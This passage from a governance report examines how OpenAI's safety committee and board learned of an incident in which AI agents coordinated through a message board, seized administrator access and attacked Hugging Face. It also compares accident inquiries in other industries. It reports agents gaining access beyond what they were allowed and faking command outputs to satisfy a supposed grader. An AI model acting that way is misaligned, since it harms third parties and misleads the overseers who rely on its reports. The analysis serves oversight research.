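| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public | OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the SSC |
| July 24 | OpenAI promised a technical report | The public | A spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the review |
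| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published their reports | The public | OpenAI listed the SSC among the bodies that oversee its safety practices |

"None known" means only that nobody has said publicly that directors knew. Executives may have told them in private, and the committee's proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's report is also mainly about technical lessons, so the company had little reason to record a phone call to a director. But the report describes which teams reported to executives and which outsiders the company called in, and it doesn't say when a director first heard about the incident.

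The table shows more clearly where the information stopped before July 21. At least two groups of staff knew about a message board, one in late May and one on June 27. On July 5, the leaders dealing with the compromise of an internal system still didn't know about the message board. OpenAI has not explained why neither group's knowledge reached those leaders, and said in August that it was still reviewing its processes.

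Unlike the managers at Blue Bell, who knew about the problem, OpenAI's security leaders did not know the message board existed, so they could not have told directors about it. Directors would have needed to hear from staff further down or see the original incident records themselves, because better briefings from the chief executive would not have been enough.

Directors might not have recognized the early signs as serious. The people who saw the first messages were specialists, and the staff on call on June 27 knew that agents were using a message board in a hacking test but still thought the test could continue. A director who talked with the May team might have heard that agents were leaving each other notes and simply found it amusing.

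The July 5 finding was different because an AI model had taken administrator control of one of the company's own systems, which is obviously serious. The finding came on a holiday weekend, and the tests were running again two days later. If a standing rule had required the company to tell directors about any such event within a day, the SSC would have known most of a week before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody can know whether its members would have kept the tests switched off. Slower reports, such as the quarterly updates under SB 53, could have arrived too late, since the whole episode took eight weeks from the first sighting to public disclosure.

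OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about its own responsibility. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day that they "should" have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

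The company has since promised clearer rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These are sensible fixes for the part of the process that failed. But the four elements of the new protocol do not include a rule for telling directors, so whether the board learns of an incident still seems to depend on an executive deciding that it is important enough.

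### What the safety committee did

The first public sign that the SSC knew about the incident is in the disclosure of July 21. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure that slowed research somewhat, and was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their impact. It had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident only the day before, so it can't have briefed the committee many times about that link. The committee may have heard earlier about the July 5 compromise, but OpenAI has not said so.

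Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting its review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On July 28 OpenAI said it would also go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In the August report, OpenAI said its investigation and repairs had gone through its established safety governance processes, and it described the committee's general role.

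These statements show that managers kept the committee informed after July 21, but not what "oversight" involved. The committee might have chosen the questions and interviewed the responders, or it might have only read drafts. The outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked with OpenAI's lawyers, and the company has not said whether any of these experts reported directly to the committee. If none did, directors received their findings through the managers whose decisions were under review.

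OpenAI mentions the committee three times in the July post and its updates but quotes none of its members. Readers cannot tell from the silence of the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, whether it pressed managers hard or simply accepted their account.

What managers knew, or chose to emphasise, also changed over the summer. On July 28 OpenAI reassured the public that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that on July 19 agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next planned release, but had different later-stage training. Both statements can be true, but the second was much more relevant to a committee that had to consider Astra's safety. A director who had only the public statements would have waited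 a month for it, though managers may have told the committee sooner.

The SSC's formal powers gave it a say in the release of GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's accounts of the incident do not describe how it used them.

The committee's role in the training pause is just as unclear. By August 26 OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It was using the time to strengthen security, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Its blog post about the pause mentions neither the board nor the SSC. In early October Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Guardian article, reported that OpenAI had also delayed its next-generation model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. If that is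 right, the researchers' concerns changed a major decision, but it is not known whether they raised them through the committee or directly with executives.

### What outside investigators could and could not examine

The terms of METR's investigation did not cover who told whom. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models were involved, how the agents reasoned, and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sighting in late May and the alert of July 19. The terms also excluded how effective OpenAI's own investigation was, and METR's investigators did not see the technical report before publication. OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but does not say whether these included what staff knew and when.

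The investigation is still useful evidence of what people can learn by seeing records for themselves. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three stays and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. For the first two stays, they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to study a broader set of 1,196.

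Wijk and colleagues write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. Nobody seems to have been misleading them. A director who visited for one afternoon and read the first selection would probably have made the same mistake and had no reason to suspect it.

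Complete records can also mislead. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the output of some of their own commands because they mistakenly believed a grader would check how they had solved the task. The investigators found only fakes that were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. There was too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of it to AI models, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

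OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The SSC could presumably have asked for the private version, but there is no public record of whether it did.

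### The dismissed researchers' letter

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the company's inquiry into the incident. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A week later the three published a letter to the SSC and two other bodies.

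OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies, but did not disclose specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to the incident or to the researchers' contact with METR. On October 9 it repeated that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

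The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He described communicating with METR as his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press. Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal.

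The letter contains one of the few public indications that OpenAI's researchers deal with directors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. They say he did this "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. This suggests that at least one researcher had a route to the board other than a slide presentation. But the letter does not name the board members, and they may not have been independent, since Altman had regained his board seat. Executives also knew about the discussions, so this was not a private channel for complaints about them.

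The researchers also mention rumours inside OpenAI, including "allegations about a shared board-level memo". They say the company never raised this with them and that they believe the allegation rests on a mistaken assumption. They do not explain what the memo was, and the public evidence does not favour either of two possible readings. The allegation may be that someone passed a confidential board paper to outsiders, which most companies would treat as serious and directors would have good reason to want investigated. It may instead be that staff wrote to directors without permission, in which case punishing them would cut off the kind of information that a safety committee needs.

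The dispute affects what directors can learn, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Two of them had firsthand knowledge of an incident whose review the SSC was overseeing, and the committee can no longer consult them as employees. Their former colleagues know that three safety researchers lost their jobs over information handling, but not exactly what they did wrong. A researcher who is unsure whether emailing a director would break the rules may well decide not to do it. OpenAI could reduce that fear while keeping its policies by telling staff plainly that they may contact SSC members about safety and what they may send them.

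The dismissals may also have been justified, and OpenAI can reasonably argue that secrecy protects safety work. Attackers could misuse details of models' hacking abilities, and a company that cannot trust its staff with those details will restrict access for everyone, including evaluators and directors.

The SSC is better placed than outsiders to find out what happened, because it could ask for the investigation file and hear from the three researchers without an executive present. The responses that Forlini and CBS News describe came from the company, and it is not publicly known whether the committee replied.

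Moskovsky Komsomolets reported that David Robinson, who led the preparation of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, resigned and published an essay about the company's culture. He wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next and could not take the care he thought safety required. This is one person's opinion, but directors rely on those safety reports, so a private conversation with him before he left would have been worthwhile.

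### California's lawsuit

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, which the SSC is part of, and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

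The complaint's reference to "oversight" concerns the tests, not the board. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). He blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) also reports. None of the allegations in this coverage is about a particular director or the SSC. The late-May sighting and the June 27 alert seem to support the claim that the attack was foreseeable, though staff did not understand at the time what they were seeing.

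Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If so, despite its power to demand documents, the state had received little that would show who inside OpenAI knew what, and probably no board papers. These are allegations in a lawsuit and have not been tested in court.

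OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He also said the company would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general. In the quoted reply, he does not directly deny the allegation about oversight or mention the board.

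If the case reaches discovery, it could produce the records missing from the table, such as the SSC's minutes for July and the papers that managers sent it. Musk's lawsuit brought out Kolter's testimony about delayed releases in the same way. California also has its own reason to ask for the committee's records, because its agreement with OpenAI covers the committee's powers. A settlement would probably leave the records private.

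## Accident inquiries in other high-risk industries

The public still does not know when OpenAI's safety committee first heard about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Official inquiries into industrial accidents can often answer such questions because investigators have legal powers to obtain internal documents and question everyone from shift workers to executives. Inquiries into an oil refinery, a drilling rig, a coal mine, a hospital and a nuclear plant have established what reassured the people in charge and, in most cases, who had already seen the danger.

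### The injury rate at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reported in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) that sixteen minutes before the explosion the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control room screen showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed, the liquid shot out of an open stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the equipment.

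BP's senior managers also relied on the refinery's injury rate, which misled them. Companies like BP have to manage both personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and accidental releases of chemicals. The standard American injury rate counts recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year, so it mostly measures personal safety. The standard rate excludes deaths, while BP's version included them but gave a death the same weight as any other injury.

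A hypothetical refinery has 2,600 workers, roughly the number at Texas City at the time. In the first year, 20 of them sprain a wrist and need treatment, so the injury rate is 20 ÷ 26, or 0.77 per 100 workers. In the second year, an explosion kills 15 workers and injures nobody else. The rate falls to 0.58 by BP's method, which counts deaths, and to zero by the standard method, which doesn't, so safety seems to have improved. A leak that happens not to catch fire changes neither figure. At the real refinery, leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that number but, according to the investigators, did not manage it.

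BP's Texas City refinery had three serious accidents in 2004: a furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire, a contractor fell to his death inside a tower, and hot water and steam killed two workers. None appeared in the safety reports that went to BP's top executives and directors, though the directors may have heard about them some other way. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said only that executives and directors either did not get the information about process risks or did not respond to it, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Regulator* (2007). BP had a board committee that monitored safety, which would have been a strong defense against an oversight suit in a Delaware court, but no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety.

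### What BP's executives heard on their visits

In July 2004 the head of BP's refining and marketing business visited the Texas City refinery. The site's managers told him that its injury rate was the "best ever", but that unplanned breakdowns had put the refinery behind target. They said that to save money they were relying on staff and procedures where they could instead of buying new equipment, and that this left a "shrinking margin for human error". At the same meeting they presented a new goal of cutting maintenance spending.

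In February 2005, five weeks before the explosion, the refinery's managers briefed two senior refining executives visiting Houston on the previous year's deaths and the poor state of the equipment. They used slides from a presentation that included the line "Texas City is not a safe place to work". The executives heard much of the bad news from the people responsible for it, so it is hard to call this a cover-up.

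BP's head of safety for refining told the investigators that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City, but did not because the injury rate had improved. They gave that improvement more weight than the warnings executives had heard in person. On those occasions, though, executives mostly heard presentations by managers, which are closer to written reports than to direct knowledge.

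The workers were much more worried. In late 2004 consultants surveyed 1,080 people at the refinery and interviewed 112. They found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among those "closest to the valve". Workers thought managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. A week before the explosion, the site's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. A director who spent an afternoon with the operators, without their managers, would very likely have heard the same fears.

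The same director might not have heard about the problem with the tower. In more than three-quarters of its start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Operators had not reported this, presumably because they had come to think of it as normal. Staff had also treated only two of eight earlier releases from the stack as safety incidents. A director who talked to workers would have learned that the refinery was dangerous, but finding the problem with the tower would have required knowing to check the start-up records.

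Government inspectors also failed to see that a catastrophe was likely, although they visited several times in the years before the explosion, mostly after deaths. Their agency chose where to inspect largely by injury rates. After the explosion, it found 301 deliberate violations and imposed a $21 million fine, then the largest in its history.

According to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, BP's own investigation traced the problems only as far up as the refinery's managers, whereas federal investigators blamed decisions by executives in London and poor oversight by the board. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident also doesn't trace problems up to the board, although there may have been no failings at that level to find.

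BP commissioned a panel of outside experts under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, on the federal agency's urgent recommendation. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of good process safety. CBS News reported that the panel wanted an independent monitor to report to the directors for five years. Such a monitor would give directors information that managers did not control.

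### The executives on the Deepwater Horizon

The panel examined only refineries, so its monitor would have had no reason to visit an oil rig. On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling company Transocean, killed 11 people and caused the worst oil spill in American history. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) concluded that BP's corporate policies still focused on production, personal safety and past results. After Texas City, BP had developed a better system for managing major risks, but it had not applied that system effectively at this well.

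Four executives, two from BP and two from Transocean, were touring the rig when the blowout happened. They had arrived about seven hours earlier on what the companies called a management visibility tour. Andrew Hopkins reconstructed the visit in *Management walk-arounds* (2011), largely from testimony to the official inquiry. All four had once worked as drilling engineers or rig managers, so they had the expertise that BP's directors lacked, as well as access to the rig.

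The visitors to the Deepwater Horizon had come partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Out of sight, out of mind* says they presented a safety award about two hours before the explosions. They also checked for hazards during the visit. One had seen a trip hazard on another rig and wanted to know whether the Deepwater Horizon had it too, according to Future Media Training's *Process Safety v Personal Safety*. The visitors' two companies were both running campaigns about hand injuries, so they asked the crew about protecting their hands.

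Meanwhile the crew was carrying out a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil and gas push in, a sign that the seal at the bottom has failed. The readings were abnormal, but the crew found an explanation for them and decided that the well had passed. The visitors came through the drillers' control room while the crew was discussing the test. One of the Transocean executives later testified that he noticed some confusion, suggested that senior rig staff stay to help, and moved the tour on. When he asked afterwards how the test had gone, he got a thumbs-up.

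Hopkins argues that the executives did look at details, as good managers should, but that they looked at a "biased sample". Pipeliner's *Keynote speech to put safety on the agenda* quotes him explaining that they concentrated on physical conditions and neglected what people were doing, and focused on everyday injuries instead of major accidents. This is understandable, since asking an experienced crew to justify its reading of a test suggests that it may not know its job, while pointing out a loose grating offends nobody. The touring executives probably also thought it was considerate to leave the drillers to their work.

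Hopkins thinks that executives who had paid attention to the well would "almost certainly" have recognised the warning signs and stopped the work. This seems too confident, because the crew was experienced too and had seen the same readings. According to The Hill's *Gulf spill investigators wonder why rig workers didn’t raise alarm over test*, an investigator for the presidential commission said there were no industry or federal guidelines on how to interpret the test. Visitors with similar training could have accepted the same wrong explanation. But they had not already convinced themselves of it, and asking what a failed test would look like might have been enough to restart the argument.

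They could also have asked who was monitoring the flow of drilling fluid. Drillers circulate fluid through a well, so if more comes out than goes in, oil or gas is probably entering. Monitoring the flow gives early warning of a blowout. In *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, a working paper for the federal investigators, Hopkins (2011) argues that neither company was serious about making this monitoring work.

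Not everyone thinks the visitors should have been more involved. *Two items from yesterday's CG-BOEM Macondo hearings* (2010), a post on the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, compares their presence that evening to getting texts from your boss while driving on a dangerous road. It recommends limiting visits to fairly low-risk stages of drilling and ending them if complications develop. That would protect crews from distraction, but executives would learn very little about how crews handle danger.

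### Pike River

On November 19, 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, killing 29 men. Four days earlier, the mine's manager had told the company's directors that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem, according to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*. A royal commission, an official inquiry that can summon witnesses, later counted 21 reports of methane at explosive levels in the 48 days before the disaster. Fastmarkets' *Pike River tragedy caused by poor management* reported that underground supervisors and workers had warned many times of a possible catastrophe.

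The directors here heard directly from the mine's manager, rather than only reading a summary, and he could have answered any question they asked. But he gave them his opinion of the gas, when they needed the gas readings. The readings would have fit on one page, and directors with no knowledge of mining could have understood them if somebody had marked the explosive level.

Pike River's directors assumed that managers would tell them about anything serious. As at Texas City, the safety statistics they received were mostly injury rates and time lost to accidents, which the commission thought were of little help in judging the risk of a catastrophe. It concluded that the directors "did not ensure that health and safety was being properly managed" (quoted in Caruana, *Pike report passes damning indictment on management neglect*).

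The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy noted that directors of larger companies are usually removed from day-to-day decisions. That distance is a weak excuse for directors of a company with one mine, as it was for the directors of Blue Bell, which had one product. Pike River was short of money and behind on production, and its chief executive had resigned two months before the explosion. Directors in that position have a motive to believe that gas in the mine is only a nuisance.

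The commission recommended deciding in advance which measurements would confirm that a mine was operating safely, and designing the company's information system to highlight any departure from them for workers and, as required, directors. Directors would then not have to depend on a manager's opinion. The commission also wanted workers to have more power to appoint inspectors who could close an unsafe mine, according to RNZ (2012). This would let people underground act without having to persuade a director, which might be more useful when methane is already building up.

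### Mid Staffordshire

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that ran Stafford Hospital in England, gave hundreds of patients appalling care between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, heard from more than 250 witnesses and gathered over a million pages of documents. In his *Press Statement*, he blamed a system that ignored warning signs and put "corporate self interest and cost control" ahead of patients. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that the suffering resulted mainly from a "serious failure" by the trust's board, which had not listened to patients. He also asked why so many bereaved families and whistleblowers had gone unheard for so long (Parallel Parliament, *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust (Inquiry)*, 2013).

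In 2007 a published comparison showed that the hospital's death rate was well above what its mix of patients would predict, which should have worried the board. The trust's leaders blamed errors in how staff had recorded patients' illnesses. This was plausible, because such errors do distort these figures, but it was also the explanation that required the least change. The directors could have tested it by going to the wards.

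Unlike BP's directors, the hospital's directors would not have needed technical training to see the problem, because anyone can notice a frightened patient who has had nothing to drink. In a House of Lords debate about the inquiry, one member who had chaired a public body said from that experience that directors should go on visits, talk to front-line staff without management present, and ask to see what patients say (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2013). This is one person's advice, not evidence that such visits improve care. Researchers have since studied that question in hospitals.

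The trust's supervisors and regulators did little better than its directors at spotting problems. Smith and Chambers (2019) recall that the government set up the public inquiry specifically to find out why these many bodies had not identified the problems sooner. A director reassured by their silence would have been treating them as independent checks, when each may have assumed that another had looked.

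### Nuclear plants and the inspector's photograph

The nuclear industry has gone further than most in having knowledgeable outsiders inspect its plants. American plant operators commonly have an independent safety review board that includes experienced people from outside the plant. Its members visit, read records, question staff and report to senior executives, and sometimes to directors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, also sends teams that include staff from other plants to watch people work. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at each site. An electricity company director who can't judge a reactor can rely on what these outsiders observe.

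In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of its reactor. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten away the steel, and one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world had almost failed. The GAO (2004), which audits the US government for Congress, called it the country's most serious nuclear safety issue since Three Mile Island. The inquiry was unusual because it examined a near miss, in which nobody was hurt.

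Signs of the damage had been there for years. An NRC task force, whose conclusions appear in *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, listed filters clogged with acid and corrosion particles, deposits on the air coolers, and large amounts of acid on the lid itself, and concluded that the damage was preventable. The GAO's report includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. The NRC's resident inspector was shown the picture during a shutdown in 2000, two years before the damage was discovered.

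An expert inspector who worked at the plant every day had seen evidence of the problem, but access and general expertise were not enough to recognize it. The task force blamed its own agency, the plant and the wider industry for not following up what other plants had already learned about this kind of leak. Without that knowledge, the rust on the lid looked like a housekeeping problem. The operator's investigators also found that management had focused on production.

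One failure does not prove that review boards and inspectors are useless. The United States had about a hundred reactors at the time, and this failure is little evidence of how many problems they caught at the rest. The consequences were also serious enough to get the operator's attention. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the operator committed to keep the plant shut until it had replaced the lid and changed the safety culture.

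### Who had already seen the problem

| Case | What reassured the people in charge | What they missed | Who had seen signs of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | A record low injury rate | More leaks and worn-out equipment | Workers, consultants and the site's own managers |
| Deepwater Horizon | Seven years without a lost-time injury, and a thumbs-up | A failed pressure test | The crew, who misread it |
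| Pike River | The manager's opinion that methane was a nuisance | Repeated explosive levels of methane | Underground supervisors and workers |
| Mid Staffordshire | A technical explanation for the death rate | Neglect of patients | Patients, families and whistleblowers |
| Davis-Besse | A plant that seemed to be running normally | Acid eating through the reactor lid | Plant staff and a federal inspector, who did not grasp what it meant |

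At Texas City, Pike River and Stafford, people close to the work knew they were in danger or that patients were suffering, and had told someone. A director with no technical background could have learned this by talking to them privately. On the Deepwater Horizon and at Davis-Besse, the people closest to the problem saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, so in private they would probably have given a director honest reassurance. Those cases needed someone with the right knowledge who would insist on a better explanation. The Hugging Face incident looks more like Deepwater Horizon and Davis-Besse, because staff saw the agents' message board and thought the test could safely continue.

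Reports and visits also failed in the same way. BP's reports measured injuries, and the executives who visited the rig asked about injuries. Visitors learn what counts as safety from the company's reports, so a visit may miss the same things the reports leave out.

### Visits that prevented an accident

Inquiries study disasters and, occasionally, near-disasters. If a director visits a refinery, notices something odd and gets a valve replaced, no investigator writes about it. The five cases therefore cannot show how often visits work, or whether companies that avoid accidents have better-informed boards. Evidence about avoided accidents is missing at BP too. In 1999 BP ordered its refineries to cut costs by 25%, and one refinery manager refused to make the full cut because he thought it unsafe. His refusal may have saved lives, but there is no way to find out.

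The warnings are also easier to recognize after an accident. Investigators at Texas City knew which tower had overflowed and could search 30,000 documents for anything related to it. Before the explosion, executives in London had received bad news from many places at once, including an internal review that found similar weaknesses in audits from 35 parts of the company. The Baker panel later found significant process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, although the explosion occurred at only one of them.

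In August 2004 the Texas City refinery's process safety manager reported that the site accounted for more than 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents that year. Even without hindsight, anyone who had asked for that figure for each refinery would have known to go to Texas City first.

### What carries over to AI developers

The easiest lesson to apply is to track the right numbers. An AI company can count how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests or how many users complain, and these figures may improve steadily while a different danger grows. The equivalent of counting BP's leaks would be counting the times a model got out of its test environment, gained access it should not have had, or ran without monitoring. Nobody has said that OpenAI kept such a count in 2026. If it had, the total would have reached at least three in about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

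Hopkins's advice on what to ask also applies well to AI companies. The executives on the rig should have asked what the crew was doing that day, what could go badly wrong, and how anyone would know. A director could ask the same questions of the people running an AI company's hacking tests. Asking them about office security or staff training would be like asking the rig crew about hand injuries.

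Whether visitors distract staff matters less at an AI company, because directors or their advisers can review the work the next day without having been present. A drilling crew's judgement about a test mostly can't be recovered the next morning, but an AI developer can keep full logs of what a model did and what staff wrote to one another about it. Directors or their advisers would still need to know what a failure looks like, which the Davis-Besse inspector did not.

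AI companies are also harder to oversee because their staff have less personal reason to raise safety concerns. Refinery workers and miners had strong reasons to speak up, because an explosion would kill them first. An AI researcher faces no special physical danger from a badly run test, and may hold shares that lose value if a release is late. A visitor therefore can't infer from calm staff that the company is safe.

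Refineries also have decades of agreed practice. The federal investigators could say that BP should have replaced the stack with a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, because companies across the industry knew this. Many tests of dangerous AI abilities have no agreed standard for passing. They are more like the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon, where experienced people interpreted an odd result without guidelines.

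AI developers also have less time to respond to problems. BP had warnings in writing about Texas City for three years before the explosion, long enough for directors to order a review, read it and send someone back to check. The Hugging Face episode was over in eight weeks. A review board that visited every three months, which would be frequent for most industries, could have missed all of it.

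## Statistical studies and trials of boards and visiting leaders

Accident inquiries don't show how often an attentive board or a visit from a senior leader prevents a disaster. Finding that out requires comparing many organisations, including ones where nothing went wrong. Most researchers who have done this studied hospitals, which have boards, frequent mistakes and published results. Some surveyed opinions, some compared organisations without changing anything, and a few chose at random which workplaces leaders would visit, none of which was at an AI developer. Only random choice can separate the effect of a visit from existing differences between the workplaces leaders visit and those they don't.

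### What experts recommended in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that asked 92 specialists what the leading AI companies should do. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that these companies should have a permanent board risk committee averaged 1.4, roughly halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

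That is weaker support than it sounds, because the average for all 50 statements was 1.39 and only 4.5% of the ratings expressed disagreement. Assessing risks before release and testing for dangerous abilities both averaged 1.9, and having an internal audit team that reports to the board averaged 1.3. Treating internal use of a model as carefully as a release averaged 1.0, the sixth-lowest score. Three years later, a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face incident.

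The survey measures the opinions of a fairly narrow group. Schuett and colleagues chose people they considered leading experts, probably favouring those they already knew, and about half the respondents worked at AI companies. The question on board committees was optional, and on average only about 38 people answered each optional question. The researchers suspect the abstract wording raised agreement. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, or what information a committee should receive.

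In 2023 the researchers found no public sign that any leading developer had a board risk committee. OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up committees that fill this role. One respondent also wanted independent directors with technical expertise in AI safety, and OpenAI has moved in that direction by appointing Kolter and Christiano. The poll therefore offers little evidence on how much these committees find out, which is now the question.

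### Hospital boards that pay attention to quality

The health policy researchers Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of 722 American hospital boards. Only 44% of the boards put quality of care among their top two criteria for judging the chief executive (O'Reilly, 2009). Few chairs had received any dedicated training in quality, according to PSNet's *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010), a summary on a US government patient safety website.

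Hospital board chairs ranked quality against five other concerns, including finances and business strategy. HealthLeaders Media reported that hospitals whose chairs prioritized quality scored better on national measures of care, and O'Reilly's article describes the link as strong. The link alone does not show that attentive boards make hospitals better.

But good management may also make a hospital's board more attentive. Managers at a well-run hospital have good data to show directors, finances don't take up every meeting, and capable people want to join the board. Excellent results also make it easier for the chair to say that quality comes first. A wealthy hospital might have both good care and engaged directors without either causing the other.

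An invented example shows how large a misleading gap can be. Suppose there are 100 well-funded hospitals and 100 poorly funded ones, and that 80% of the well-funded hospitals and 40% of the others provide good care, whatever their boards do. Now suppose 70 of the well-funded hospitals have attentive boards but only 30 of the poorly funded ones do. Of the 100 hospitals with attentive boards, 68 will provide good care (56 well-funded and 12 poorly funded). Of the 100 with inattentive boards, only 52 will. A researcher who didn't know about the funding would find a gap of 16 percentage points between the two groups, all of it due to funding.

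Researchers can adjust for funding if they have measured it, but it is much harder to adjust for a talented chief executive, who may both improve care on the wards and involve the board in overseeing it.

A similar survey in England by Jha and others, answered by 132 of 171 board chairs, makes the American result look less secure. The English chairs had more expertise in quality than the American chairs and spent a larger share of their time on it, but the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's results was generally weaker. Attention may matter less than it appeared to in the American survey, or English boards may have been too alike for a link to show up.

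The chairs in both countries also tended to greatly overestimate how good their own hospitals were. This is probably the surveys' most useful result about what directors know. The English chairs spent more time on quality and had more expertise, but still rated their hospitals too favourably. The directors of Mid Staffordshire, who accepted a technical explanation for their hospital's high death rate, may have been an extreme case of a common error.

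Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) studied both boards and managers in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*. They used surveys of a large sample of American and English hospitals, according to PSNet (2016). Directors don't treat patients, so any benefit from a board has to reach the wards through the people it supervises. For example, directors might ask for infection figures, and managers might then track infections more closely. The relationship they found fits that explanation, but it could also run the other way, with good managers bringing their directors better information and so teaching them what to ask.

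### China's 15 days on site

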